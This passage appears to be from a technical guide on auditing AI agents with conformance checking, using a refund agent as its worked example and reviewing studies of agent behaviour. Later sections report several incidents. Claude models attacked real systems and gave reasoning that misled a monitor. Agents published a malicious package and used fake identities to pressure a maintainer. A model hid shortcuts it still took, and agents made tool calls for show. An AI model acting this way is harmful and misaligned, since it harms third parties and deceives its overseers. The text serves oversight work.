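VLRN and VLPRRN now have an alignment cost of 10 each, and LVPRN has a cost of 2. If the denominator uses the same costs, the fitness scores are 0.75 for VLRN, 0.80 for VLPRRN and 0.95 for LVPRN, which is much closer to how the manager would rank them. However, the mean over all 100 runs is 0.964, hardly lower than before, so the ten refunds still can't be seen from the average.

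To make those visible, the auditor should use the moves in the alignments to count each type of departure separately. A model move on P means the check is missing, and an unpaired log move on R means an extra refund call. If a run has both a log move and a model move on the same activity, the agent took that step at the wrong time. Without this rule, the auditor could wrongly report that six runs had no order lookup.

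| Departure | Runs affected | Runs where it could occur |
|---|---|---|
| Refund without a recorded policy check | 10 | 80 |
| Second call to the payment function | 4 | 80 |
| Order lookup before verification | 6 | 100 |

This table is more useful than any of the averages. It also shows how often each departure occurred among only the runs where it was possible, since an agent can't make an unchecked refund in a run where it declines the request.

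The costs affect both which departures the software finds and how it scores them. In the Vienna melanoma study by Rinner and colleagues, the default costs were 2 for a missing event and 3 for a wrong one. When a patient missed several check-ups and then came back, marking the new visit as a mistake had a lower total cost than recording all the missed ones. The longest gap in the data was 19 visits, so the team set the costs to 1 for a missing event and 20 for a wrong one. An agent's auditor should read some of the alignments before relying on the counts, especially for runs with many departures.

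Some departures also vary in size. If the agent may refund up to $100 without approval, an all-or-nothing penalty is the same for a refund of $101 as for one of $1,000. *Towards Multi-perspective conformance checking with fuzzy sets* (2020) proposes a penalty that rises gradually with the size of the departure, but acknowledges that turning experts' knowledge into such a curve is not easy. The log would also have to include the refund amounts.

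Clinical researchers have tried other weights. *Data-Driven Guideline Adherence in Data Representation and Compliance Measurement* describes an index with five components: added steps, omitted steps, changes of order, changes of duration and missing documentation. Missing documentation has the lowest weight, and the other four have equal weights. A lower weight for missing records would make sense for an agent that can check the policy without the check appearing in the log. But equal weights for the rest would bring back the problem of the misplaced lookup.

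### Missing steps, extra steps and learned costs

A score that counts only missing steps can differ greatly from one that also counts extra steps. *Development of population‐level colon cancer pathway concordance measures and association with survival* (Ieraci, Eberg and colleagues, 2022) applied both kinds to 10,187 patients in Ontario. The first was the share of recommended events that a patient received. The second was an edit distance, which counts the insertions and deletions needed to turn the patient's record into the recommended pathway, much like an alignment in which every deviation counts as one.

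The median patient scored 1.0 on the simple count and 0.5 on the edit distance. Almost everybody had the recommended diagnostic tests, but many also had additional consultations and scans. The edit distance was more strongly associated with survival. Among patients with stage II cancer, a score ten percentage points higher was associated with a 36% lower hazard of death on the edit distance and a 7% lower hazard on the simple count. Ieraci and colleagues adjusted for age, other illnesses and several other factors, but sicker patients may still have needed more scans, so the extra events were not necessarily harmful.

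For the refund agent, a simple count of required steps would find the ten missing policy checks and overlook the second refund calls entirely.

Costs chosen by hand can depend on which manager chooses them. Chan, Eberg and colleagues (2019) calculated them from data instead in *An Inverse Optimization Approach to Measuring Clinical Pathway Concordance*. They represented each stage III colon cancer patient's care as a route through a network of activities, with a cost for each connection. An algorithm first searched for costs that gave the recommended pathways the lowest total cost. It then adjusted the costs to lower the totals for patients who survived and raise them for patients who died.

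In *Inverse Optimization* (2021), this method turns costs into a score from 0 to 1 by dividing a patient's excess cost over the lowest-cost route by the excess cost of the highest-cost route with the same number of steps. The score had a statistically significant association with survival and did better than several edit distances. When Chan and colleagues set the costs using only the recommended pathways, the association could disappear or reverse, so the outcome data were essential.

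Learned penalties for deviations are suitable for auditing agents only if the recorded outcome includes the harm that the rule is meant to prevent. Suppose the shop used customer satisfaction to learn the penalty for each deviation. Customers who receive refunds they are not entitled to will tend to be satisfied, so the method would assign a low penalty to skipping the policy check.

### The computing time of alignment

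An alignment can take a long time to calculate because the software searches through combinations of a position in the trace and a state of the model. The shop's strict net holds a single token, which can be in one of six places, so a trace of five events, which has six positions, gives only 36 combinations. But if a model lets 20 steps happen in any order, it has 2²⁰ states, one for each set of steps already done, and a trace of 200 events then gives more than 200 million combinations. Good search methods usually skip most of these, but they aren't guaranteed to.

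Schwanen and van der Aalst showed that the problem is PSPACE-complete for Petri nets with at most one token in each place, and for the well-behaved workflow nets that are standard in process mining. This means that every known method can take exponentially more time as the problem grows. For process trees, which build a model from nested sequences, choices, loops and parallel blocks, the problem is NP-complete. NP-complete problems are thought to be easier than PSPACE-complete ones, but they still have no known method that is always fast.

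For some models, the time grows only polynomially, either because every activity appears just once in a process tree or because each transition has one input and one output place and the number of tokens is fixed. Each of the shop's nets meets one of these conditions. The model for a coding agent may not, because an activity such as "run tests" could appear at many points in it.

Hospitals and companies often save time by aligning each variant once and reusing the result. This reduces the number of alignments for the refund log from 100 to five. It helps much less with the public collection of 1,824 customer service runs, which had 1,521 different sequences.

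*A novel trace-based sampling method for conformance checking* suggests aligning only a sample of the traces. A sample can give a good estimate of the mean fitness, but it may miss rare variants. Token replay is another option because it passes through each trace only once. *Process Mining of Patient Flow in an Emergency Department* (2026) uses it on a log with 884 variants and reports both precision and fitness. An auditor could replay every run and align only those with missing or remaining tokens.

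### Scoring runs against rules

An auditor who wrote rules instead of a flow model can score each run by the rules it broke. The AgentLTL framework of Elkoussy and Perez writes its rules in temporal logic and gives each one a weight. If *G* is the set of rules, *V* the set of those that a run violated and *w* the weight of a rule, the compliance score is

*C* = 1 − (sum of *w* over *V*) / (sum of *w* over *G*).

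Suppose the shop gives a weight of 4 each to "no refund before a policy check" and "at most one refund", and a weight of 1 each to "a notice after every decision" and "no order lookup before verification", for a total of 10. VLRN and VLPRRN each break one rule of weight 4 and score 0.6, while LVPRN breaks one of weight 1 and scores 0.9. The report can list the broken rule beside each score, so the auditor doesn't have to interpret tokens or moves.

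This score also has weaknesses. It treats each rule as either satisfied or violated, so a run with ten refunds scores the same as a run with two. The mean over the 100 runs is 0.938, which again hides the unchecked refunds. VL, the run that stops without a decision, gets a perfect 1.

The refund standards so far are also the same for every request. The net permits either a refund or a refusal after the policy check, so if the agent wrongly declined some of the 20 requests in the VLPDN runs, neither alignment nor the rules would show it. *MANTRA* (2026) generates separate checks for each test case. In one example, an employee asks for a monitor that is already in stock, so any run in which the agent orders a new one breaks the rules. *ContractEval* (2026) builds an expected workflow for each request from written instructions and compares the agent's behaviour with it. To do this for real refunds,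 an auditor would have to find out which orders qualified.

### Which rules the agents broke

Elkoussy and Perez tested seven models on twelve task templates. Each template was a procedure for the agent to follow, such as repeating a calculation until a total reached a target, choosing the next tool based on the last result, or processing every item in a list. The tools did simple arithmetic and had uninformative names such as "tool_a", so a model could not guess the procedure from them. Correct runs needed between 2 and 50 tool calls, and each model made 360 runs without intervention.

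The rules for each task fell into six layers:

| Layer | What the rules check | Weight of each rule | Pass rate, lowest and highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent took the right branch and avoided the forbidden one | 2 | 65% to 100% |
| 2 | Arguments stated in the task were correct | 1.5 | 74% to 100% |
| 3 | The whole sequence of calls was in order | 4 | 11% to 69% |
| 4 | Particular pairs of calls were in order | 3 | 14% to 81% |
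| 5 | The agent made the right number of calls to each tool | 3 | 86% to 98% |
| 6 | All arguments were exactly right, including calculated ones | 1 | 68% to 100% |

The models mostly chose the right tools and called them the right number of times, but often in the wrong order. Every model had its lowest pass rate on the whole-sequence rules. The rules on pairs of calls accounted for 55% to 77% of the weighted loss, depending on the model.

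High compliance and correct answers often did not occur together. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the right answer in 94% of its runs but had a mean compliance of only 0.735. Qwen3-Next-80B had a higher compliance, 0.874, but gave the right answer in 43% of its runs.

Some of these ordering failures may not matter. Elkoussy and Perez observed that models sometimes batch calls that the procedure requires in sequence. With arithmetic tools that have no side effects, a different order can give the same result, which would help explain how DeepSeek-V4-Pro got so many answers right. The score may also count one mistake several times, since a misplaced call can break the rule for the whole sequence and the rules for several pairs. Elkoussy and Perez gave exact arguments a low weight to limit similar repeated counting, because one early arithmetic error makes every later argument wrong. The auditor of a real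 agent can limit the problem by writing rules only for pairs whose order matters, such as the policy check and the refund.

### Answers that do not rest on tool results

An agent can make every required call in the right order and then ignore the results. To test for this, Elkoussy and Perez asked three models 160 questions about where a function or class was defined in 16 public software projects. The agents could list directories and read files. They counted an answer as grounded if everything it named appeared in a tool result, which here meant a file the agent had opened.

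With ordinary instructions, the two larger models, Qwen3.5-397B and Gemma-4-31B, answered about half the questions correctly, but none of their correct answers was grounded. They had apparently relied on memory or inferred the location from directory listings, which did not count as evidence. The small model, Qwen3.5-9B, gave grounded answers in about half its runs, but nearly all of those answers were wrong. It often opened a file and then named it, although the function was somewhere else. Grounding therefore measures whether the agent looked at the things it mentions, and correctness has to be tested separately.

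More answers passed when the agents were instructed to use only what they had read or say that they did not know, but 92% of Qwen3.5-397B's passing answers were refusals. A refusal passes automatically because it names no files or functions to check. An auditor should count refusals separately.

The rule was also more lenient than a language model that judged the same runs. The rule accepted 20.9% of the answers, while the model rated 6.4% as fully supported. They agreed on 77.6% of the runs, but Cohen's kappa was 0.09 because both rejected most answers and would often have agreed by chance.

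For the refund agent, a grounding rule could require every order number and amount in the customer's notice to appear in a result from the order system or the payment function. This would catch a notice of an $80 refund when the agent paid $40. But a notice that reads only "your refund is on its way" would pass even if the agent had paid nothing. The shop would therefore also need a rule that a successful payment precedes any such message.

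### Checking during a run

An auditor normally checks finished runs, but software can use the same rules to block some violations before they happen. It adds each proposed tool call to the run so far and tests the result before allowing the call. This works only for rules that an unfinished run can break in a way no later action can fix. Formally, a rule κ can be enforced during a run if there is some beginning τ such that the whole run τσ violates κ for every possible continuation σ.

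| Rule | When a violation becomes certain |
|---|---|
| No refund before a policy check | When the agent requests the refund |
| At most one refund | When the agent requests the second refund |
| A notice within three steps of a decision | At the third step, if there has been no notice |
| A notice after every decision | When the run ends |
| Every run contains a decision | When the run ends |

Violations of the last two rules can't be confirmed right away because the missing event may still happen. *Conformance Checking of Mixed-paradigm Process Models* (2020) distinguishes rules that are temporarily violated from those that are permanently violated. After a refund, the notice rule is temporarily violated until the agent sends the notice. If the shop wants to act sooner, it has to add a deadline, as in the third row.

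The shop also has to define when a run ends. A customer may leave a chat open for hours, and a crashed agent will never report that it has finished. The shop could, for instance, treat a session as over after 24 hours without activity and then apply the remaining rules.

Scores for unfinished runs also need care, because an ordinary alignment counts steps the agent has not yet reached as missing. Aligning VLP with the shop's model adds the decision and the notice as missing steps and gives a fitness of 0.75, although the agent has done nothing wrong. Harry and Samara computed alignments for sepsis cases that were still in progress, and anyone who does this for agents should let the model stop at the point the trace has reached. With token replay, the software can report a missing token immediately but can count the remaining tokens only when the run ends.

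Elkoussy and Perez also tested software that intervenes during a run. In one setting, it blocked a call that broke a rule and warned the agent, but let the call through if the agent immediately repeated it unchanged. This raised compliance for five of the seven models. Gemma-4-31B's compliance rose from 0.789 to 0.961, and its share of correct answers rose from 51% to 91%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's compliance also improved, but its share of correct answers fell from 94% to 71%. Three of the models had their lowest compliance in a harsher setting that ended the run after repeated violations, because they had no chance to recover.

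Allowing repeated calls would be a poor rule for refunds, because an agent that retries after a timeout may send an identical request. Ending the run can also do harm. If the software stops the agent just after a payment, the customer gets the money but no notice, and a colleague who sees the unfinished request may pay it again.

Intervention also changes what a later audit measures. If the software blocks every unchecked refund, the log of completed actions will show perfect compliance with that rule, however often the agent tried to break it. In the shop's action vocabulary, R doesn't include blocked payments, so the auditor needs to label them separately to distinguish a careful agent from one that the software keeps stopping.

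## Deciding which departures matter

The strict model of the shop's procedure flags 20 of the 100 refund runs. The auditor has to work out what caused each departure before reporting it as a finding against the agent. In the hospital audits, physicians had good reasons for many departures, and others existed only in the data.

### Five causes

Suppose the auditor looks into the ten VLRN runs, in which the agent paid a refund with no recorded policy check, and finds this:

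| Cause | Runs | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Logging fault | 3 | The policy server's own log contains a request from each run, but the monitoring software lost the span |
| Labelling fault | 2 | The order tool also returned a decision on the refund, and the mapping labelled the call only as "look up order" |
| Outdated rule | 1 | The shop had recalled the product and decided to refund every buyer without a check |
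| Justified adaptation | 1 | The policy server was down, and the agent got a supervisor's approval before paying |
| Violation | 3 | The server was working but received no request, the rule applied, and nobody had approved an exception |

The agent broke the rule in three of 80 refunds, or about 4%, although the raw count of departures was ten, or 12.5%. Only those three runs are reasons to change the agent, while the other seven are reasons to fix the logging, the mapping or the written procedure.

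Testing for the causes in this order makes sense because an auditor can't judge a decision from a faulty record of it. The auditor also needs separate evidence before calling a departure a violation. If the policy server kept no log, the auditor couldn't tell a lost record from a skipped check and should report the run as unresolved.

*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) describes faulty records that made completed steps look missing. The study used τ²-bench, in which agents serve simulated customers of an airline or a shop. In some runs, a language model had to approve each change to the database, but it received only the first 800 characters of each message. In one run, the order's status began at character 950 of a tool result. The checking model rejected a legitimate change five times, mostly because it could not confirm the status, and the software ended the run. In another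 run, the shortened record left out the step in which the customer had proved their identity. An auditor using these shortened records would have made the same mistakes.

The auditor has to go back to the raw records to find labelling faults. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (Wang, 2026) used software to compare the moves that language models decided on in poker with the moves they made. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the two differed in 26.4% of the cases the software could read when it inferred the decision from the model's free text, and in 0.7% when the model had to state its decision in a fixed format. With free text, the software often picked up a move that the model had only mentioned in passing.

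A rule can be wrong from the start as well as outdated. *PolicyGuard* (2026) reports that a checklist generated by GPT-5.4 from an airline's policy gave some passengers three free bags instead of four. An auditor using that checklist would wrongly flag an agent for allowing those passengers a fourth bag. Benchmarks contain similar errors. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) flagged several airline tasks in τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, as invalid because of policy inconsistencies, such as a cancellation that met none of the policy's conditions. Before blaming the agent, the auditor should compare the rule with the policy in force on the day of the run.

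How often a departure occurs can also hint at its cause. *Willful Disobedience* found that Claude wrote to the customer and called a tool in the same message in 128 of its 140 runs. A departure that common probably comes from a fixed habit of the model, or from a rule that the surrounding software makes hard to follow, rather than from a decision about a particular customer.

The hardest distinction is between a justified adaptation and a violation. *Soteria* (2026) describes an agent that upgraded an airline booking to business class, which made it eligible for cancellation, and then cancelled it. The benchmark gave full credit, but *Soteria* counts the upgrade as a workaround that the policy does not permit. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) describes another task in which the benchmark's own reference answer upgrades a basic economy booking and then changes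 its flights, which the policy does not allow in basic economy. The airline might reasonably allow upgrades for flight changes but not for cancellations, since a cancellation may cost it the whole fare. It has to decide whether customers may upgrade to become eligible, and the auditor can then add its decision to the rules.

*Soteria* also reports that the agent cancelled without checking whether the customer had already flown part of the trip. But the agent had retrieved the booking details, and if these included the flight status, the check could appear to be missing only because of a labelling fault.

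A useful test of an adaptation is whether the responsible manager would have approved it, knowing what the agent knew at the time. Unlike a physician, an agent has only the authority that the company gave it.

### Asking the agent for a reason

An auditor can ask a physician why a patient's treatment departed from the guideline. Physicians may misremember or make excuses, but they are accountable for their answer, and colleagues can compare it with the patient's notes. When an auditor asks an agent, the model generates new text from whatever part of the transcript it receives. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that language models have no access to the internal processes that produce their outputs, so they may give coherent reasons that did not cause the decision.

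Anthropic had to revise a public account of several incidents for this reason. In July 2026, it reported that Claude models had attacked real computer systems during security exercises, apparently because they believed the systems were simulated. The models had been told there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In September, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on Claude's statements.

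For the new assessment, researchers tested the explanation by restarting Claude Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript after editing the evidence it had seen. If the belief in a simulation had caused the attack, stronger signs of a real system should have stopped it. These signs made the model more likely to mention possible harm but did not meaningfully change its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Its answers to follow-up questions were inconsistent, and it admitted possible harm more readily when told that no outside observer would see its response. The model's reasoning also misled an automated monitor, which accepted that the system was simulated.

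The same method can support an explanation. Claude Opus 4.7 had assumed a real company was a permitted target. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead with it much less often, so the assumption probably did affect its behaviour.

The shop's auditor could restart the three unexplained VLRN runs in a test system, just before the refund. If the agent explains that each order obviously qualified, the auditor can change the order date so that it obviously doesn't. If the agent still pays without checking, its explanation was wrong. Each test needs several repetitions because a restarted run can go differently from the original. One internal Anthropic model broke off its attack in the original exercise but continued in most of the restarted runs.

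Explanations are not worthless, however. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked 18 models for simple judgements, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and for their reasons. Other models then predicted what each would answer for a slightly different patient. If the predictions are correct in a share *a*₀ of cases without the explanation and *a*₁ with it, the gain is

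(*a*₁ − *a*₀) / (1 − *a*₀).

The explanations removed between 11% and 37% of the errors in predicting a model's next answer. A rise in accuracy from 80% to 84%, for example, removes a fifth of the errors. A model's own explanations helped more than those of other models that had given the same answer. But between 5% and 15% of the explanations were so misleading that all five predicting models got the next answer wrong. GPT-5.2 justified letting a car hit four men instead of swerving into four women by saying that it should not take active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve. The study tested only single yes-or-no judgements, so the figures may not apply to explanations of long runs.

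An agent may also cite the right rule in its explanation without applying it. In one of Wang's examples, the model estimated a 42% chance of winning and needed 16.7% to break even. It stated the rule that it should raise if its chance was more than five percentage points above break-even, but then it only called. Claude Haiku 4.5 made 218 such errors, and 99.5% of them were on the cautious side. These errors fell from 13.9% of decisions to 6.8% when the model was told to apply the rule mechanically.

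The shop could make similar errors easy to find by requiring the agent to record the order's age, the time limit and its decision in separate fields. An auditor could then spot a refund for a 45-day-old order under a 30-day limit without interpreting the agent's prose, but would still have to check the recorded age against the order system.

### Harmful runs that conform

A run can satisfy every rule in the audit and still do harm. Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues examine one form of this in *Compositional Policy Violations* (2026), where each step passes its own check but the whole run breaks the organisation's policy. They distinguish four types, with invented examples from insurance and office purchasing:

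| Type | Example | Check needed |
|---|---|---|
| Authority creep | Policy sends an application with three or more exceptions to a senior reviewer. One arrives with four, but three processing steps each remove one, so it goes through without review | Recount the exceptions in the original application |
| Threshold laundering | Past losses of $210,000 pass a check against a $250,000 limit, then a later document adds $75,000 | Apply the limit to the final total |
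| Cumulative sum violation | An agent makes three purchases of $90, each below the $100 limit, and exceeds the daily limit of $250 | Add up the day's purchases |
| Context collapse | Successive summaries drop four of the five facts that matter before an underwriter reads the file | Compare the file with the original application |

A check that sees only one step cannot detect any of these, however accurate it is. Conformance checking can do better because it examines whole traces, but activity names alone are often not enough. An auditor could catch the threshold example with a rule that requires a new check after every new loss document. Catching the purchases also requires the amounts. Suppose the shop demands approval for refunds over $100, and its agent refunds $90 in each of three runs about the same customer order. All three runs have the trace VLPRN and a fitness of 1. To find the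 $270 total, the auditor has to group the events by customer order and add up the refunds.

Context collapse is harder to find because the steps and their order are normal. Kurady and colleagues cite a study in which facts that put other facts in context made up 25% of the source but 9% of its first summary. For example, a reviewer might read about a $180,000 loss without learning that it was still under investigation. The auditor needs the original documents to notice the omission, and has to judge whether the missing facts would have changed the decision.

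The paper gives no data on how common these violations are, and its example of authority creep is debatable. Kurady and colleagues count judgement calls as authority creep, but not error corrections. Two of the three removals, a duplicate insurance claim and a corrected address, look like corrections. Restoring only the third exception would bring the total to two, still too few to require a senior reviewer. An auditor would need the insurer to say which removals it allows.

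In other harmful runs, the harm comes from the content of a single call. Claude Mythos 5 registered an email address and an account with PyPI, a public library of Python software, and published a package there. Any developer might take these steps, but this package was malicious, and 15 systems installed it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed a similar case in its *Incident Report* of August 2026. According to its statement, quoted by Out-Law, an agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and used fake identities to pressure the maintainer to approve it. The maintainer noticed and refused. In an event log, these actions might appear only as "create account", "submit code" and "write comment".

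Rules about arguments can catch some harmful content. The shop could require each refund to go back to the card used for the order, which would expose an agent that sends the money elsewhere. Other content has to be read, but a filter that takes little compute can reduce the amount of reading. Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the search flagged. Its earlier search had covered only about 141,000 transcripts and missed one of the four incidents. Such a filter finds only what its designers thought to look for, so it can't replace reading a random sample of runs in full.

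### What different evaluators miss

Many companies would have a language model judge the runs instead of writing rules. Im tested how well such judging works on 2,160 runs by two GPT-4.1 models from 2025. The benchmark's own scoring compared the final database and the required actions with a reference answer. A language-model judge read the conversation and the tool calls. A simple boundary check compared only whether the task called for a change to the database and whether the agent made one.

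The consistency of the main judge, GPT-4.1-mini, was not evidence of its accuracy. The judge gave the same verdict twice on 98.2% of the runs but agreed with native scoring on only 56.2%. It passed 929 of the 1,007 runs that native scoring failed. The boundary check agreed with native scoring on 76.1% and with the judge on 78.2%.

To find out which evaluators were right, two people labelled 120 of the runs without seeing any automatic verdict. They found 53 runs in which the agent made the wrong decision about changing the database. In 11 of these, the agent made a change when it should have made none. They judged 55 runs fully correct. The judges in this table read the full transcripts:

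| Evaluator | Forbidden changes caught, of 11 | All wrong decisions caught, of 53 | Correct runs failed, of 55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native scoring | 11 | 40 | 9 |
| Boundary check | 11 | 24 | 2 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1-mini with the policy | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5 | 34 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with the policy | 11 | 51 | 40 |

GPT-4.1-mini approved nearly everything, with or without the policy document. GPT-5.6 Sol was a much better judge without the policy. With the policy, it caught nearly all the bad runs but also rejected most of the good ones, so an auditor who tested it only on known violations would have greatly overestimated its accuracy.

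The boundary check caught all 11 runs with forbidden changes, but this was expected. A run counted as one of the 11 only if it contained a change that the reference answer did not call for, which is exactly what the check detects. The check missed 29 of the 53 wrong decisions. In 25 of the 29, the task did call for a change, but the agent made the wrong one or made it at the wrong time. If the shop's agent refunded $400 instead of $40, the boundary check would pass the run. The check also needs to know in advance whether each request deserves a refund.

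None of the evaluators judged policy compliance reliably. Calling every run compliant would have matched the human labels about 69% of the time, after weighting the sample to represent all the runs, and no evaluator did better. The human labelers also found compliance difficult to judge. They agreed on 65% of the runs at first and 74% after discussing the criteria, but Cohen's kappa was still only 0.31. In that discussion, they decided to count a run as compliant if its final state was, even if the agent had made mistakes and corrected them along the way. The study therefore provides little evidence about whether judges notice skipped or misplaced steps.

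Auditors can use a language-model judge to flag departures for them to investigate. Fixed rules are better for anything that can be checked in the log, such as whether a policy check preceded the refund. Before relying on a judge for the rest, auditors should test it on runs that people have labelled, including many correct ones.

### Comparing agents and versions

A company choosing between two agents will probably look first at how often they succeed. AISI warns that agents with similar average pass rates may have different safety properties, for example if one is more likely to misreport its progress. *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (Badertdinov and Golubev, 2026) tested how much agents with similar success rates differ in how they work.

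The researchers collected 143,209 runs of agents repairing software and found 60 pairs of agents whose success rates were within one percentage point of each other on at least 50 shared tasks. Both agents in a pair used the same surrounding software but different language models. They compared the agents on six measures, including the number of actions, the share spent exploring the code and the number of test runs. Every pair differed on at least two measures, and 58 of the 60 differed on at least three.

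To find out how many of these differences could be due to chance, the researchers split each agent's runs into random halves and compared the halves. They differed on at least one measure in 30.5% of the comparisons but on three or more in only 0.8%, so chance can easily explain a single difference between agents but cannot explain most of them. An auditor who compares two versions on six kinds of departure should likewise expect that a difference on only one of them could easily be due to chance.

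Labelling errors also affect these results. The parser that named the actions agreed with a panel of six language models on 82.4% of them. Two agents with the same success rate may have solved different tasks, but agents can also work differently on the same task. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both solved one task in all five attempts, with Claude averaging 62.4 actions and 12.4 test runs, compared with 15.0 and 3.4 for GPT. This difference doesn't show which agent is safer, because the extra testing may be careful or merely repetitive.

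An auditor should treat a change in an agent's settings as a new version, even if the model is the same, because settings can affect how the agent acts. When Badertdinov and Golubev raised the reasoning effort of Claude Opus 4.8 from low to the highest level tested, the average number of actions rose from 31.3 to 54.4. The share of runs in which the agent inspected its changes after the last edit rose from 12.7% to 66.8%.

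Suppose the shop updates its refund agent, and runs with a skipped policy check fall from 10 in 100 to 4 in 100. The difference is 6 percentage points. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two shares and *n*₁ and *n*₂ the numbers of runs, the usual approximate 95% interval for the difference is

(*p*₁ − *p*₂) ± 1.96 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂).

Here the interval is 0.06 ± 0.07, or about −1 to 13 percentage points. The update may have removed most of the skipped checks, or it may have made no difference. If the true rates are 10% and 4%, the auditor needs about 280 runs of each version for an 80% chance of an interval that excludes zero.

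Giving both versions the same requests in a test system can reduce the number of runs needed. Let *b* be the number of requests on which only the old version skipped the check, and *c* the number on which only the new one did. With *n* requests, the margin becomes

1.96 × √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*) / *n*.

If the old version also skipped the check on all four requests where the new version skipped it, then *b* = 6 and *c* = 0, and the interval runs from about 1 to 11 points, which is fairly good evidence of an improvement. But if the two versions skipped the check on entirely different requests, then *b* = 10 and *c* = 4, and the interval is again about −1 to 13 points.

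These intervals don't account for errors in the log or the labels. The auditor has to classify the causes of departures the same way for both versions, because better logging alone could reduce the count from ten to four. If the comparison uses real customers instead of a test system, the two versions should also have handled a similar mix of requests.

### Training agents on conformance scores

A developer might also use a conformance score as a reward in training, but this risks teaching the agent to produce the right sequence of actions without doing the work those actions are meant to involve. For example, a refund agent could raise its score by calling the policy tool before every payment and ignoring the result.

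The best evidence that such training can help comes from mathematics. In *Rewarding Structural Conformance of Reasoning using Process Mining*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2025) used a language model to label the steps of written solutions with 20 activities, such as "apply theorem" and "check validity". They built a small process model from each solution and aligned it with the steps of a stronger "teacher" model. They then added the harmonic mean of fitness *f* and precision *q*, 2*fq*/(*f* + *q*), to the reward for a correct answer.

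The effect depended on the training method. With one method, the average score on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 17.2 to 30.7 (the paper reports 32.5, but its individual scores average 30.7). With two other methods it rose slightly, and with a fourth it fell from 22.3 to 20.8. In a longer experiment with a different model, the conformance reward and the best of these methods together raised the score on a set of olympiad problems from 53.8 to 67.7. So rewarding conformance can go together with better answers, at least when training also rewards correctness.

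The same study shows that a model readily adapts to the score. The model wrote longer solutions when Lee and colleagues used only fitness, which penalises missing steps, and shorter ones when they used only precision, which penalises unnecessary steps. Its answers were less accurate with either measure alone than with both combined.

The activity labels also came from the model's own text, so a sentence that looked like a check could earn credit even if the model had checked nothing. The study did not test for this. When the researchers replaced the 94%-accurate teacher with one that was 68% accurate, the trained model's scores fell by less than seven points on every benchmark. They concluded that the structure of the teacher's reasoning matters more than whether its answers are right. This is convenient for training, but it also means reasoning can earn a high conformance reward and still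 be wrong.

A stronger warning comes from Google, which accidentally penalized a model's written reasoning. The model learned to stop mentioning shortcuts that it still took. Rewarding only the final result does not avoid the problem, because a model can guess an answer and then write a fluent justification for it, as *Monitorable Chart Reasoning Agents via Verifiable Process Rewards* (2026) points out. The paper's remedy is to reward the process as well, including whether the model gathered the right evidence from a chart before drawing conclusions.

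Real tool calls are harder to fake than written reasoning, but an agent can still make them for show. The shop's auditor can test for this with requests that should fail the policy check. If the agent calls the policy tool, receives a refusal and pays anyway, the trace is VLPRN and conforms perfectly, even though the check had no effect. The developers should keep these test requests and some of the audit's rules out of the training data, because otherwise the agent may learn just to pass the audit.
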